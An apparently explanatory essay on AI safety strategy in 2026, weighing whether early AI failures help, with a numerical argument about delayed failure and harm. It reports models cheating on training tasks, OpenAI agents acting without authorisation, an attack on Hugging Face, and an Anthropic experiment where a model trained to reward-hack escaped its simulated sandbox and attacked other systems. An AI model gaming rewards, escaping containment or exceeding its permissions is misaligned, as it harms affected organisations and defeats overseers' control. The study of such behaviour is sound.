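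Anthropic reports that in April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of them for problems, such as tasks that a model could solve only by cheating. It suspects that this work may have prevented more serious incidents. If so, the work may also have prevented the news coverage that would have followed.

Cappelen and colleagues make a related but more formal argument about a climber and chalk. The expected harm from AI failure is p × H, where p is the chance that AI eventually fails and H is the harm if it does, which grows with how powerful the AI is when it fails. In their argument, p is always 1, and safety measures raise H by delaying failure until AI is more powerful.

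Suppose an early failure would do 10 units of harm and a later one 50. If failure is certain and safety work only delays it, the work raises the expected harm from 10 to 50. To reduce expected harm, safety work would have to lower the probability of the later failure below 20 per cent, or make that failure less than a fifth as harmful as it would otherwise be. Both requirements are demanding, but not impossible.

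Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep up with danger for long. Even if it keeps up on average, it might sometimes fall behind, and one lapse could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If the chance of a disastrous lapse were 2 per cent a year, the chance of at least one over 50 years would be about 64 per cent. But this assumes that the yearly chance never falls, and people can learn from small failures how to prevent later ones.

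This is at least partly what happened after July. The climber in the analogy falls once, whereas AI developers have had several failures and continued, with more protection each time. OpenAI stopped training, isolated its systems from the internet and extended its monitoring. Small failures can therefore reduce p as well as limit H, which is a reason to have them early and not to treat the first one as final.

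This doesn't mean safety researchers should let failures happen, because nobody can guarantee that a failure will stay small, and researchers can produce warnings on purpose. OpenAI slowed Astra because of test results. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating, then put it in simulated versions of that summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked other simulated systems, without harming anyone. Anthropic's April freeze and November delay didn't follow public accidents either, although Amodei says the July attack helped change his mind.

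Real accidents may still persuade people whom a laboratory result would not. But in 2026 they influenced the companies much more than they influenced the American government. Two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Trump vowed not to stifle AI, and no American law yet requires any developer to stop. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).
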